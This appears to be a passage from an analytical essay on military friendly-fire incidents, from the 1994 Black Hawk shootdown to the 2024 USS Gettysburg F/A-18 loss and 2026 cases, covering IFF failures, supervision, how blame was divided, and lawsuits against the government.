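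Sailors and naval aviators also belong to separate professional communities. In January 2025, the heads of the Navy's surface and air forces presented early lessons, including that the two communities should train together more effectively (Breaking Defense, *Navy’s vice chief speaks out on friendly fire*, 2025). The shootdown shows that this kind of accident can happen within a single service, though one case cannot show that boundaries between services are harmless.

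### How the ship lost track of the jets

The table combines the times that Shukla and Air Force Times give.

| Zulu, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 1649 | Defending fighters take off with working data links |
| About 1815 | Gettysburg loses Link 16; strike aircraft take off for Yemen |
| About 2003 | The strike aircraft turn for home; commanders reassign some of them to defence |
| Just after 2100 | Link 16 returns |
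| 2151 | The last strike aircraft lands |
| 2323 | Gettysburg detects two tracks coming in |
| 2324–2325 | The ship announces that it is engaging and fires its first missile |
| 2325–2326 | The ship fires its second missile |

The air wing's air defence brief did not reach all the units involved, and the air and missile defence commander, who was Gettysburg's own captain, had not fully approved it. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone representing him at the rehearsal. His crew had only a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other. The watch team in the ship's combat information centre did not understand how the jets would leave and return.

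Because of this gap, the crew could not identify a jet by its expected path. A jet about to land flies low and straight towards the carrier, as an anti-ship missile would. The first F/A-18 was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Someone who knew the plan for returning aircraft could have recognized that it was coming in to land.

The Houthis, the Yemeni movement the strike had targeted, retaliated sooner than the carrier group expected, so commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships. The captain told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his chain of command to voice concern. He therefore knew the plan had changed, but the change came during his ship's Link 16 outage, when the crew could not rely on the link to show which jets now had which task.

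The outage ended more than two hours before the ship fired, so its role as a cause is easy to overstate, but it may have left the crew with an outdated idea of which aircraft were flying. The link also remained unreliable afterward. The investigation lists a problem with the messages in which each aircraft on Link 16 reports its own position and identity. If those messages had appeared on the screen, the returning jets would have been labeled friendly even without IFF.

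After the last strike aircraft had landed, several defending fighters, their tankers and an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft were still in the air, but Gettysburg's watch team believed that all friendly aircraft were back. They may have heard that the strike had returned and taken it to mean everyone, but this is a guess. Some radio calls from the returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information.

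Several other problems arose at about the same time. The ship changed its watch, although some sailors had been on duty for more than nine hours. The crew reduced the coverage of their main radar to protect a landing helicopter and restored it only shortly before they fired. The Hawkeye's radar also had a fault. When the two F/A-18s appeared on Gettysburg's displays, the system labelled them "unknown", and the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

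That belief was wrong but plausible. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official as saying the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The captain fired in what he believed was self-defence, less than two minutes after the first detection.

The first crew saw the launch and thought Gettysburg was aiming at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second crew, about five nautical miles behind, saw the first jet explode and a second missile rise. Their pilot accelerated and turned, and the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. AP reported that the ship stopped this missile, but the aircrew's account suggests that it missed. Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly jet as a target. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red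 Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) reports that the ship's crew nearly fired on it before someone aboard shouted "abort".

Even the ship's own helicopter received no warning. It was approaching the deck when the ship's crew fired the first missile, and the flash overwhelmed the pilots' night-vision goggles. The crew waved the helicopter off to one side but did not order it to get clear, and fired the second missile while it was still close by.

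### A display that looked complete

A combat display draws a symbol for each track, with a label that summarizes the information from the radar, IFF and the data link. If IFF fails, the radar keeps the symbol moving, so the display looks as full as before. In 1994, the AWACS computer likewise kept the helicopters' track moving after contact faded.

Gettysburg's IFF failed in several ways. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing "stale IFF video", meaning old replies that stayed on the screen. At other times the system did not display replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. It also failed to match IFF data with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar measurements from ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

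An operator might see a track with no current friendly reply whether it was a missile, a jet with a broken transponder, or a jet whose reply had been lost inside the ship's own equipment. The label "unknown" covered all three. A crew who believed their equipment worked would naturally take the label to mean that the track had not replied, when the ship's equipment may have lost the reply.

Some invented numbers show how much the difference matters. Suppose that a missile never answers, that 2 percent of friendly transponders fail independently, and that the ship's own IFF is out 5 percent of the time. (Eleven failures a day, each lasting six and a half minutes, would add up to about that.) If two friendly jets approach and both seem silent, the ship's equipment is by far the likelier culprit:

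> 0.05 ÷ (0.02 × 0.02) = 125

A fault in the ship is 125 times as likely as two separate faults in the jets. A crew who overlooked a possible fault in their own equipment would think two missiles 2,500 times as likely as two friendly jets to produce this silence. Allowing for such a fault reduces the ratio to about 20. If the crew know that their IFF is out, the ratio is 1, and they can't use the silence to distinguish missiles from jets. A second silent track should therefore make a crew more suspicious of their own receiver, although they could easily mistake it for confirmation of an attack.

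Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account of the failure months before the Navy published its report. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he explains that Aegis, the ship's combat system, automatically challenges a target before firing and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. He says that Mode 5 replies, the aircraft's own position reports, and reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators were all getting stuck in the software that night. One of those operators had recognized the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported it by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud.

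If this is right, one fault disabled several apparently separate checks and left the ship free to fire, because the automatic safeguard blocked a launch only if it received a positive reply. Designers could instead block every launch unless the IFF had recently passed a test, but then a broken receiver might leave the ship defenceless against a real missile. A warning on the display that the IFF was unreliable would have been cheaper and safer than either rule.

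Eyer does not name his informants, so his story about the electronic warfare operator calls for caution, but Navy officials later confirmed the general point. One said the problem with how IFF worked with other parts of the combat system was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet.

### Who had to announce the failure

The operators who reset the equipment were the first people able to give a warning. Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the final five hours before it, the crew reset the IFF five times and told nobody above them. Under the strike group's standing orders, every American ship was expected to have a fully working system, and Shukla considers the crew's failure to report the problem a direct violation of those orders.

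The Navy's definition of an equipment casualty may have made it easier not to report faults. A fault counts if the crew cannot correct it within 48 hours and it affects the ship's main mission. On a literal reading, a fault that disappears after a reset never qualifies, even if it comes back eleven times a day. This definition suits equipment that stays broken, but a crew needs to know about an intermittent fault within minutes. The word "casualty" has a looser meaning in the log.

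The sailors going off watch also had to tell their replacements about the IFF malfunction, in a handoff that took place inside a single room. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators, who would have to interpret a missing IFF reply, did not know about the malfunction.

The captain was responsible both for reporting his ship's faults and, as air and missile defence commander, for knowing about any fault that weakened the group's picture. Accounts differ on how much the strike-group staff knew. Air Force Times reports that they had left weeks of IFF failures essentially unaddressed, while Shukla says they were unaware of the ship's IFF problems. They may have known that the system had a poor history but not that it was failing that night.

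Crews relied on commands above them to learn about software faults. Eyer says that the Navy's engineering command decides which faults to fix before delivery and does not tell ships about the rest. Even without knowing about a fault, Gettysburg's crew could have announced the symptoms they saw every day. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed off the investigation that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Each fault may have seemed tolerable to the people who knew about it, but he was in a position to consider the faults together.

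Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on technology. That criticism is only partly fair. Many of the sailors knew that the IFF often failed, which was a good reason to check an unknown track by voice. But no crew can treat every instrument as broken during a missile attack, so they need to know which one to distrust at that moment.

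### Five minutes without a cease-fire

At 2325 Zulu the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the battle for the admiral, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

Most of that delay turned out not to matter, because the ship had already fired both missiles. An order could no longer have prevented the first launch. The second came about 40 seconds later according to Shukla, or 92 seconds later according to WHRO. To prevent it, the battle watch captain would have had to understand the report, give the order and get through to Gettysburg within that time. For the remaining three or four minutes, the aircraft still in the air depended on the people aboard Gettysburg to hold their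 fire.

The staff also had an earlier chance to intervene. Gettysburg announced the engagement by radio before it fired, and the carrier's approach controllers already knew about the first jet. Eyer says at least one person on the carrier broadcast on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act. The War Zone reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them.

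This silence was dangerous because, under command by negation, a ship may fire unless a supervisor objects. A confused supervisor who says nothing therefore allows a shot that silence would have prevented if the ship needed permission. The arrangement is still defensible against cruise missiles, because a ship and its crew could be lost while waiting for permission. But it requires the supervisor to be ready to object quickly and on incomplete evidence.

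The radio call to stop shooting meant that at least one target was probably friendly, because a cruise missile has no crew to make such a call. Other tracks might have been missiles, so a general cease-fire carried some risk. The battle watch captain could instead have told Gettysburg to break off the attack on the tracks near the carrier while somebody checked them.

The investigation concluded that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. It also found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and persisting when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that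 superior officers are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous.

The finding about the second shot seems right about the staff's duty but a little optimistic about how much time they had to act, at least if the interval was 40 seconds. Even so, their failure is hard to describe as a responsibility gap, because they had the duty to supervise the ship and the authority to stop it, and people around them had the necessary information. In 1994 and 2003 that information often had to pass between services, whereas here part of it only had to pass from one person on the carrier to another.

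The captain's responsibility is less clear. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it against "the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. "Available" seems to include things that his sailors knew and had not told him. That standard is demanding, but not unfair for an officer whose ship had logged IFF failures every day for a week. He left the ship in January 2025, after a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has redacted what action it took against him or anyone else.

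## How inquiries and military courts divided the blame

The record of discipline after the 1994 shootdown of the Black Hawks is much fuller than the Navy's because Congress asked GAO to review the Air Force's investigation. GAO's report shows which officers the military charged, which it punished and, in many cases, why it did not punish the others.

### The inquiries of 1994

In July 1994, after the Secretary of Defense approved the accident board's report, the Air Force sent it to three commands. Air Combat Command dealt with the AWACS crew, US Air Forces in Europe with the fighter pilots and the operation's staff, and the US Army in Europe with its own people.

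Under military law, an inquiry officer in such cases gathers evidence and can file charges. If the charges are serious, an investigating officer holds a hearing and recommends what to do with them. A senior commander then decides whether to order a court-martial, punish the accused officer without a trial (nonjudicial punishment) or send an administrative letter. The most severe letter is a reprimand, followed by an admonition and then counselling.

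Air Combat Command's inquiry covered seven people: four officers of the AWACS crew, the air component's representative aboard, the mission director on the ground and the commander of the AWACS squadron. The lawyer who would normally have advised on the case had already advised the accident board, so the Air Force disqualified him and gave the case to a different headquarters. The new inquiry team took fresh testimony, flew in an AWACS, watched simulated missions and questioned controllers who had not been on the flight. At the end of August the inquiry officer charged five of the seven with dereliction of duty, but not the squadron commander or the mission director.

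The hearing on those charges lasted about two weeks in October and included 48 witnesses. The investigating officer, a military judge, recommended a court-martial for the senior director, nonjudicial punishment for the en-route controller, and no further proceedings on the charges against the other three.

The European inquiry, which covered the two pilots and five senior members of the operation's staff, was much less thorough. The inquiry officer commanded the fighter wing that included the pilots' squadron. His team took no testimony and relied entirely on evidence the accident board had gathered. He thought that all seven might have been derelict in their duty, that all except the intelligence officer might have committed negligent homicide, and that the pilots might have committed involuntary manslaughter. But he charged only two senior staff officers, with dereliction, and the wingman,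 with dereliction and negligent homicide. The Air Force dismissed the charges against the staff officers without a hearing.

At the wingman's hearing in November, the government called one witness, the lead pilot. He testified under immunity, which barred prosecutors from using his testimony against him but not from charging him on other evidence. The defence called no witnesses but submitted 116 exhibits, including a 102-page account of the facts and the law. The investigating officer recommended dismissal, and the Air Force dropped the charges.

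The Army considered one officer, the colonel who was the task force's chief of staff, and took no action against him.

In August 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff added his own measures. The table gives the results for all 15 officers.

| Officer | Result of the 1994 inquiries | Air Force chief of staff, August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| AWACS senior director | Court-martial; acquitted | Negative evaluation; no controlling aircraft for at least three years |
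| AWACS en-route controller | Reprimand, probably the nonjudicial punishment | Negative evaluation; the same three-year bar |
| AWACS zone controller | Reprimand | Negative evaluation; recommendation of the same bar |
| AWACS mission crew commander | Reprimand | None |
| Air component's officer aboard | Reprimand | None |
| AWACS squadron commander | Retired without the promotion he had been selected for | None |
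| Mission director | None; judged blameless | None |
| F-15 lead pilot | Reprimand | Negative evaluation; no flying for three years |
| F-15 wingman | Charges dropped; reprimand | Negative evaluation; no flying for three years |
| Task force commander | Admonition; moved to a post without command | Negative evaluation |
| Air component commander | Probably an admonition | Negative evaluation |
| Director of plans and policy | Counselling; lost a medal | None |
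| Air component's director of operations | Probably none | None |
| Task force intelligence officer | Probably none | None |
| Task force chief of staff (Army) | None | None |

Some entries are inferences. GAO does not name the second officer who received an admonition, but it was probably the air component commander, who received one of the chief of staff's letters correcting evaluations that had ignored earlier discipline. GAO's summary lists one acquittal, one nonjudicial punishment, nine administrative letters and three officers with no action against them, but GAO describes only eight of the letters. The ninth may have gone to the squadron commander, the only one of the 14 Air Force officers whose outcome is otherwise unaccounted for.

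In February 1995 two panels of pilots considered whether the lead pilot and the wingman were fit to fly, and both panels recommended that they stay qualified. Senior commanders agreed but moved the lead pilot to training or other noncombat aircraft and the wingman to a desk job.

The chief of staff overrode that decision in August, 16 months after the shootdown and six days after a congressional hearing at which relatives of the dead had complained. The prospect of the hearing may have prompted his review, but the hearing itself did not, because the Secretary of the Air Force had asked him nine days before it to look at the case. The chief of staff said the military justice process had worked as it should and only the performance evaluations were inadequate. The wingman, a lieutenant colonel, later retired as a major, which the Secretary determined was the last grade at which he had served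 satisfactorily.

### Reasons for letting people go

The AWACS inquiry officer ruled out manslaughter charges. He thought negligent homicide charges were possible against some of the crew, but advised against them because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". In criminal law, another person's later act can break the causal link between negligence and a death, especially if nobody could have expected it.

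"Unforeseeable" is the weak part of this argument. The AWACS crew had to tell fighter pilots which aircraft were friendly because pilots can get this wrong. If the crew fails to do so and a pilot mistakes a friendly helicopter for an enemy one, that is the kind of accident the crew was there to prevent. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the absence of a warning that would have stopped the attack counts fully as a cause, whatever the pilots did afterwards. The inquiry officer may still have been right about the likely verdict, because the crew could reasonably have expected a careful visual check and the pilots made a hasty one.

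His argument applied only to homicide. An officer can be derelict in his duty without causing a death, so charging five people with dereliction was consistent with that argument.

The European inquiry officer charged the wingman with negligent homicide and did not charge the lead pilot. If the pilots' mistake broke the chain of causes, one would expect the pilot who made it to face the most serious charge. GAO gives no reason for the decision, but it reports that the inquiry officer, like the accident board, thought the wingman's answer, "tally two", had given the lead pilot reasonable grounds to believe that his wingman had also seen two Iraqi helicopters.

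The investigating officer cleared the wingman by reconstructing the order of the radio calls. If the lead pilot announced the engagement before the wingman answered, the lead pilot was no longer waiting for confirmation and had relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. The investigating officer thought this order was more likely. The wingman had described it three times, first in a recording he made in the cockpit about 45 minutes after the shootdown. The lead pilot had begun to play down how much he had needed the confirmation.

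The lead pilot therefore seems to have avoided charges because he relied on his wingman, while the wingman seems to have avoided them because the lead pilot had not relied on him. These conclusions can only just be reconciled. The lead pilot fired about a minute after he called "engaged", so he could have committed himself first and then taken the wingman's answer as reassurance. But in that case the wingman had most of a minute to say that he could not identify the helicopters. He then fired a missile at the lead pilot's direction and destroyed the second helicopter. It is hard to see why a pilot about to fire should have no duty to know what he is firing at.

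The two Air Force inquiries also disagreed about causation. The European inquiry officer thought the task force commander and the air component's leaders might have committed negligent homicide, although they were further from the attack than the AWACS controllers. If the pilots' mistake broke the causal link between the controllers' conduct and the deaths, it should have broken it for the generals and colonels too. The disagreement made no practical difference, because only the wingman was charged with homicide.

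The Army's legal adviser gave four reasons for taking no action against the colonel:

- He had concentrated on the matters that the task force commander assigned to him.
- He had "neither specific direction nor specific reason" to check what passed between the director of plans and policy and the air component.
- He was the newest senior officer, and the only one from the Army, on a staff drawn mainly from the Air Force.
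- He had relied on experienced colonels, and the failures had occurred under them.

These are good excuses for a newcomer, but they weaken with each month in the post. They also contrast awkwardly with the treatment of the director of plans and policy, apparently the officer who did not know that fitting helicopter flights into the schedule was his job. His ignorance only reduced his penalty, while the man who was supposed to oversee the staffs was excused because he did not know. On this reasoning, no one between the director and the task force commander had a duty to notice that the exchange had failed.

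Most of these decisions are defensible individually, since a prosecutor has to prove a case against one person at a time, but together they meant that the Air Force tried nobody for the deaths. The AWACS decision moved responsibility for the homicides to the pilots, and the two decisions about the pilots moved it back and forth between them. The government had already used the lead pilot as a witness by the time the wingman's hearing shifted responsibility to him. Prosecutors could still have built a case on his earlier statements and the AWACS tapes, but GAO mentions no attempt.

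The letters divided the failure into parts, much like the fragmentation Braham and van Hees describe. Each officer answered only for his own lapse, so nobody answered for the whole failure. The officials who assigned the letters did not always weigh the parts the same way. The zone controller, a second lieutenant on his first operational mission, ended up with a heavier penalty than his crew's commander.

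### Uneven evidence

The gaps in the accident board's report matter more because the European inquiry into the pilots had only the board's material. The AWACS inquiry did its own investigating and could fill some of the gaps. GAO found that a more complete report could have influenced the later discipline.

That material did not include the order, given a week before the shootdown, that fighter pilots must obey the air component's representative aboard the AWACS. The board's report also did not discuss discipline among the F-15 pilots. An officer who had served as the representative told GAO that there had been so many lapses by early 1994 that the air component called a group safety meeting about them. The lapses included near collisions, unsafe take-offs and unsafe mid-air refuelling.

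The inquiry officer was also in an awkward position. Military law normally leaves the first decision on charges to an accused officer's immediate commander, who knows him and the unit. But the wingman commanded a squadron in the inquiry officer's wing, so if the squadron had a discipline problem, the wing's supervision was a fair subject for the inquiry.

GAO wanted to ask the officers who had run the inquiries whether any superior had put improper pressure on them, and it promised not to ask how they had reached their decisions. The Defense Department refused to allow these interviews, which limited GAO's investigation. The department argued that any intrusion by Congress would endanger the independence of military justice. This is a real concern in general, since members of Congress could use such interviews to press for convictions. It is a less convincing reason to refuse questions about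 whether commanders had interfered, because interference would threaten the same independence.

GAO found no evidence of improper influence in the material it could read, but it had less material on the pilots. In the AWACS cases, six officials, including the Secretary of the Air Force, had given statements denying improper influence. They did so because the senior director's lawyer asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that the Secretary of Defense had influenced it. The three officials who handled the European cases gave no such statements, probably because none of those cases reached a trial. The evidence about outside pressure is therefore weakest in the pilots' case, the one in which relatives might most want to know why there was no trial.

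### A chain of causes or two failed crews

The accident board's president described a chain of events that began when the task force failed to give its components clear guidance. The components then misunderstood their responsibilities, the operation failed to integrate Army helicopters with Air Force flights, the AWACS crew made mistakes, and the chain ended with the two pilots.

A special Air Force task force examined the same accident that summer. More than 120 people spent over 30,000 hours on the work, mainly to find out whether the shootdown was an isolated incident or a sign of a bigger problem. They concluded that it was isolated and attributed it to two failures by individual crews. The AWACS crew had not built and passed on an accurate picture of the airspace, and the F-15 pilots had misidentified their target.

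Both breakdowns are also in the board's chain, so the two accounts do not contradict each other on the facts. The Air Force version leaves out the earlier links, partly because its task was to help Air Force commands correct their own problems, and those links lay in a joint headquarters and its dealings with the Army. But an inquiry limited to one service is likely to miss failures between services, and this accident had many. The task force also recommended retraining and recertifying every AWACS crew, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one crew.

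The choice between these accounts affects who seems to deserve punishment. The Air Force delivered its conclusion about the two crews on 30 September, less than two weeks before the hearing for the AWACS officers began. GAO found no sign that anyone used the report to influence the hearing, but the officers had to defend themselves just after their own service had named their crew's performance as one of only two causes.

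### For and against punishing individuals

The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters were not acting hostile. He assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he acknowledged that they could have been Syrian or Iranian. The wingman said in hindsight, "We should have taken another pass." Both pilots had read the rule that required them to report an unidentified aircraft, and neither was under threat. They had too much control over the outcome to fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

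Several officials thought the pilots' conduct was a major cause. The air component's director of operations blamed a lack of training and discipline and said they had "made a terrible mistake". The 1994 inquiry had also examined his own conduct, so he had some interest in that conclusion. The operations officer of the pilots' squadron had less reason to blame them, but he also thought they had acted hastily and should have asked more questions. Milder measures had already been tried, but a safety meeting and a direct order had not been enough. If commanders respond to a broken rule only by reorganizing the staff, other pilots may conclude that the rule is optional.

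The first argument against disciplining the pilots is that much of their conduct was ordinary. The accident board's senior legal adviser thought that they had been unnecessarily aggressive, but he also said that the operation's managers had let standards slip so far that pilots may no longer have routinely reported to the air component's representative. Punishing two pilots does little to change a common habit. It may also be unfair to them, since others did the same on days when no friendly helicopter was present.

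The threat of punishment also makes it harder to find out what happened, because a witness who may face charges has good reason to say little. In a safety investigation, the lead pilot could have spoken under a promise of confidentiality, but the Secretary of Defense had chosen a more public kind of inquiry. Prosecutors then had to give the lead pilot immunity to get his evidence against the wingman, which made it harder to prosecute the lead pilot for starting the attack.

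Discipline is easiest to justify where someone broke a duty that he knew about and could easily have kept. The wingman's answer to a direct question comes closest. The zone controller is a much weaker case, because his superiors had put him on the radar with too little preparation and let the experienced instructors rest. A military can punish the first kind of failure and fix the second, but publishing a finding about two crews gives everyone else an excuse to stop looking for other causes.

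### 2003: eight factors and no one at fault

Neither the American nor the British government found anyone to blame after a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, killing two airmen. The American inquiry found that the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The military charged and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service. The British board listed eight contributory factors, which by definition implied no fault.

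The outcome for the Patriot crew is reasonably consistent with 1994, because the crew followed their rules while the F-15 pilots broke at least one. The inquiries were inconsistent in how they treated senior officers. In 1994 they examined the conduct of the brigadier general who commanded the task force and of several colonels. In 2003 the published American finding covered only the crew and the Tornado's faulty transponder. If soldiers kill two allies by following procedure, an inquiry should also ask who approved the procedure and who had seen the tests in which the computer mislabelled aircraft. The British factors describe what was wrong with the criteria and the rules of engagement but do not identify who wrote them.

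Obedience did not fully excuse the soldiers involved in the second shootdown, which killed a Navy pilot. Central Command found that they had broken a launch procedure beforehand, though they may not have known that readying a launcher would fire it.

### 2024: an admission and many redactions

Air Force Times reports that Gettysburg's captain "was relieved from his post" in January 2025. He had completed a normal two-year tour, and the Navy uses "relieved" whenever one officer takes over from another, so the word does not show that he was punished. Navy officials would not say what else they had done to hold people accountable, and they blacked out that part of the investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the captain was punished, even though the investigators called his decision to fire unreasonable.

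The aircrews were frustrated well before the report came out. Investigators looked into why some of their accounts had reached social media and found that the aircrews were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat and because there "seemed to be a lack of accountability". Secrecy about discipline protects the officers' privacy, but it also leaves the people the ship fired on unable to judge whether the Navy took the matter seriously.

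Vice Admiral Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted in writing that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk. He added that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question more and to back each other up better. The Navy was more open in this respect than the other services had been, since the public record for 1994 and 2003 contains no comparable admission by so senior an officer.

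But Wikoff made his admission while signing off an investigation into forces that had been under his own command. A superior would have to decide whether the admission should have consequences, and the public version of the report does not show that anyone did. Thompson's warning about leaders who take responsibility with few consequences to themselves applies here, at least until the Navy discloses more.

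Luck also affects how severe the discipline can be. The missile hit the first jet, but its crew had already ejected. If they had died, prosecutors could have considered a charge of negligent homicide, as they did in 1994, even though the decisions in the ship's combat centre would have been the same.

### 2026: the F-15Es and Port Shuaiba

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. The military's first account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which had mistaken the jets for attackers during a raid by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM thanked Kuwaiti forces for their support and promised more information when available.

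The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story in which three people familiar with the first reports said that a Kuwaiti fighter might have shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, but that Central Command had not publicly confirmed this.

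"Air defences" can include fighters, so the official statement and the press reports may both be right. Whether a ground battery or a fighter fired matters for responsibility, because a battery crew might have misread a radar track, while a pilot might have had a chance to look at the aircraft. Either could have been acting on a controller's instructions. Nothing published so far shows who identified the jets, what the Americans had told the Kuwaitis about the jets' route, or whether any IFF challenge failed, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which handoff went wrong.

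Later official documents have added little. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) noted in May that researchers for Congress had compiled their list from news accounts and official statements, and that the Pentagon had not yet published its own assessment of the war. The list has since grown to 81 aircraft. For the three jets, Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites Central Command's announcement of 2 March. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* predicted that the cause might stay hidden for some time, which it attributed to the administration's dislike of transparency. A simpler obstacle is that the United States cannot discipline Kuwaiti personnel, and publishing a finding against an ally during a war would strain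 relations.

Less than a day before the jets went down, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. Although this was an enemy attack rather than friendly fire, the Army's report on it is a recent example of how the military handles failures that involve several headquarters. Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a report of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blank. Radar did not detect the drone, and no alarm sounded. About 20 minutes before it struck, the port's loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and soldiers took off their protective gear. The report concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and its readable parts recommended commendations and no discipline.

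Many of the sworn statements in the same report contradict the Army's finding. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding* (2026) quotes soldiers who had tried to get a counter-drone system for the port. One recalled hearing that it was "not a priority" there. Another said his unit had asked for overhead cover for the operations centre, but the materials went to a different site. A major had reported surveillance drones over the port before the strike and knew of no action taken in response.

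These accounts do not prove negligence. A commander with too few defensive systems has to leave some places exposed, and the soldiers at one port could not know what other sites needed. But "every effort" is a strong claim about a site whose requests for protection had failed, and the readable parts of the report contain little analysis to support it.

The investigation's independence is open to question. US Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, started it, and according to the Associated Press, the two generals named in the report had moved soldiers to the port on orders from that headquarters and Central Command. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that one of the survivors, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation. The 1994 accident board at least had members from both the Army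 and the Air Force, and its summary became public within months.

### The F-16 and the new official term

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and an uncrewed boat rescued the pilot. *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Iran first claimed to have shot the jet down, then said the Americans had done it themselves. Two days later Central Command said, based on a preliminary assessment, that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A full investigation is under way.

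Central Command did not say that anyone fired, but an unnamed American official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it is still unclear whether they hit it. The public also does not know what kind of aircraft fired, who directed it, or whether a computer had classified the F-16 as a threat, so it is too early to compare the case with the older ones.

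On the same day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced the switch from "friendly fire" to "incorrect targeting". He argued that there is nothing friendly about such an attack and that the military owes its members accurate language. He has a point, since the old term can sound callous to the families of the dead. The new term also makes it explicit that somebody or something made an error.

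The new term describes these accidents less accurately in two ways. It does not specify who was hit, so in ordinary English it would equally cover a bomb dropped on the wrong building, and it covers only the final step. The F-15 pilots did target the wrong aircraft in 1994, but the schedule, the radio frequencies and the division of work aboard the AWACS had failed before the pilots saw the helicopters. The Patriot crew's targeting was incorrect too, although the American inquiry found that they had followed their procedures. A reader who knows only the new term would look first at whoever chose the target.

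The change also makes these accidents harder to study. American records already use both "fratricide" and "friendly fire" for the same events, and a search for either term will now miss the newest cases.

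## Legal claims against governments and manufacturers

Relatives of the dead can also sue for compensation. A lawsuit can reach the company that designed the equipment, which military justice cannot, and a trial can bring out evidence about how the equipment failed. But in the leading American cases about combat deaths, judges dismissed the claims before trial.

### Claims against the government

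Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to claims over government employees' negligence, with a list of exceptions. (A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which a court can award damages.)

For members of the armed forces, the main obstacle is the rule the U.S. Supreme Court adopted in *Feres v. United States* in 1950. The case concerned a soldier who had died in a barracks fire in New York, which his executor blamed on negligence. The court held that the government was not liable for injuries to service members "incident to service". The decision has many critics, but Figley (2019), a law teacher who defended it before Congress, argues that the judges tried in good faith to determine what Congress had intended. Deaths from misdirected missiles are also incident to service, so the rule barred the families of the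 American service members killed in 1994 and 2003 from winning damages from the government, however negligent other units had been.

The act also excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war", whoever the victim is. The best-known case about this exception concerns Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was protecting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. Minutes after the ship opened fire, the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes had the computerized Aegis air defence system, as Gettysburg did in 2024. Relatives sued the government for negligently operating the ship and several companies for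 design defects in Aegis.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that judges could not review a military operation. It noted that courts had done so before, and that awarding money does not involve telling commanders what to do. But it held that the combatant-activities exception barred the claim against the government. The court thought a deliberate and organized series of clashes on a significant scale was enough to trigger the exception, even though Congress had not declared war. The exception applied whether the crew had acted carefully or negligently.

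The judges gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this exception:

- The threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful, and Congress did not want great caution in battle.
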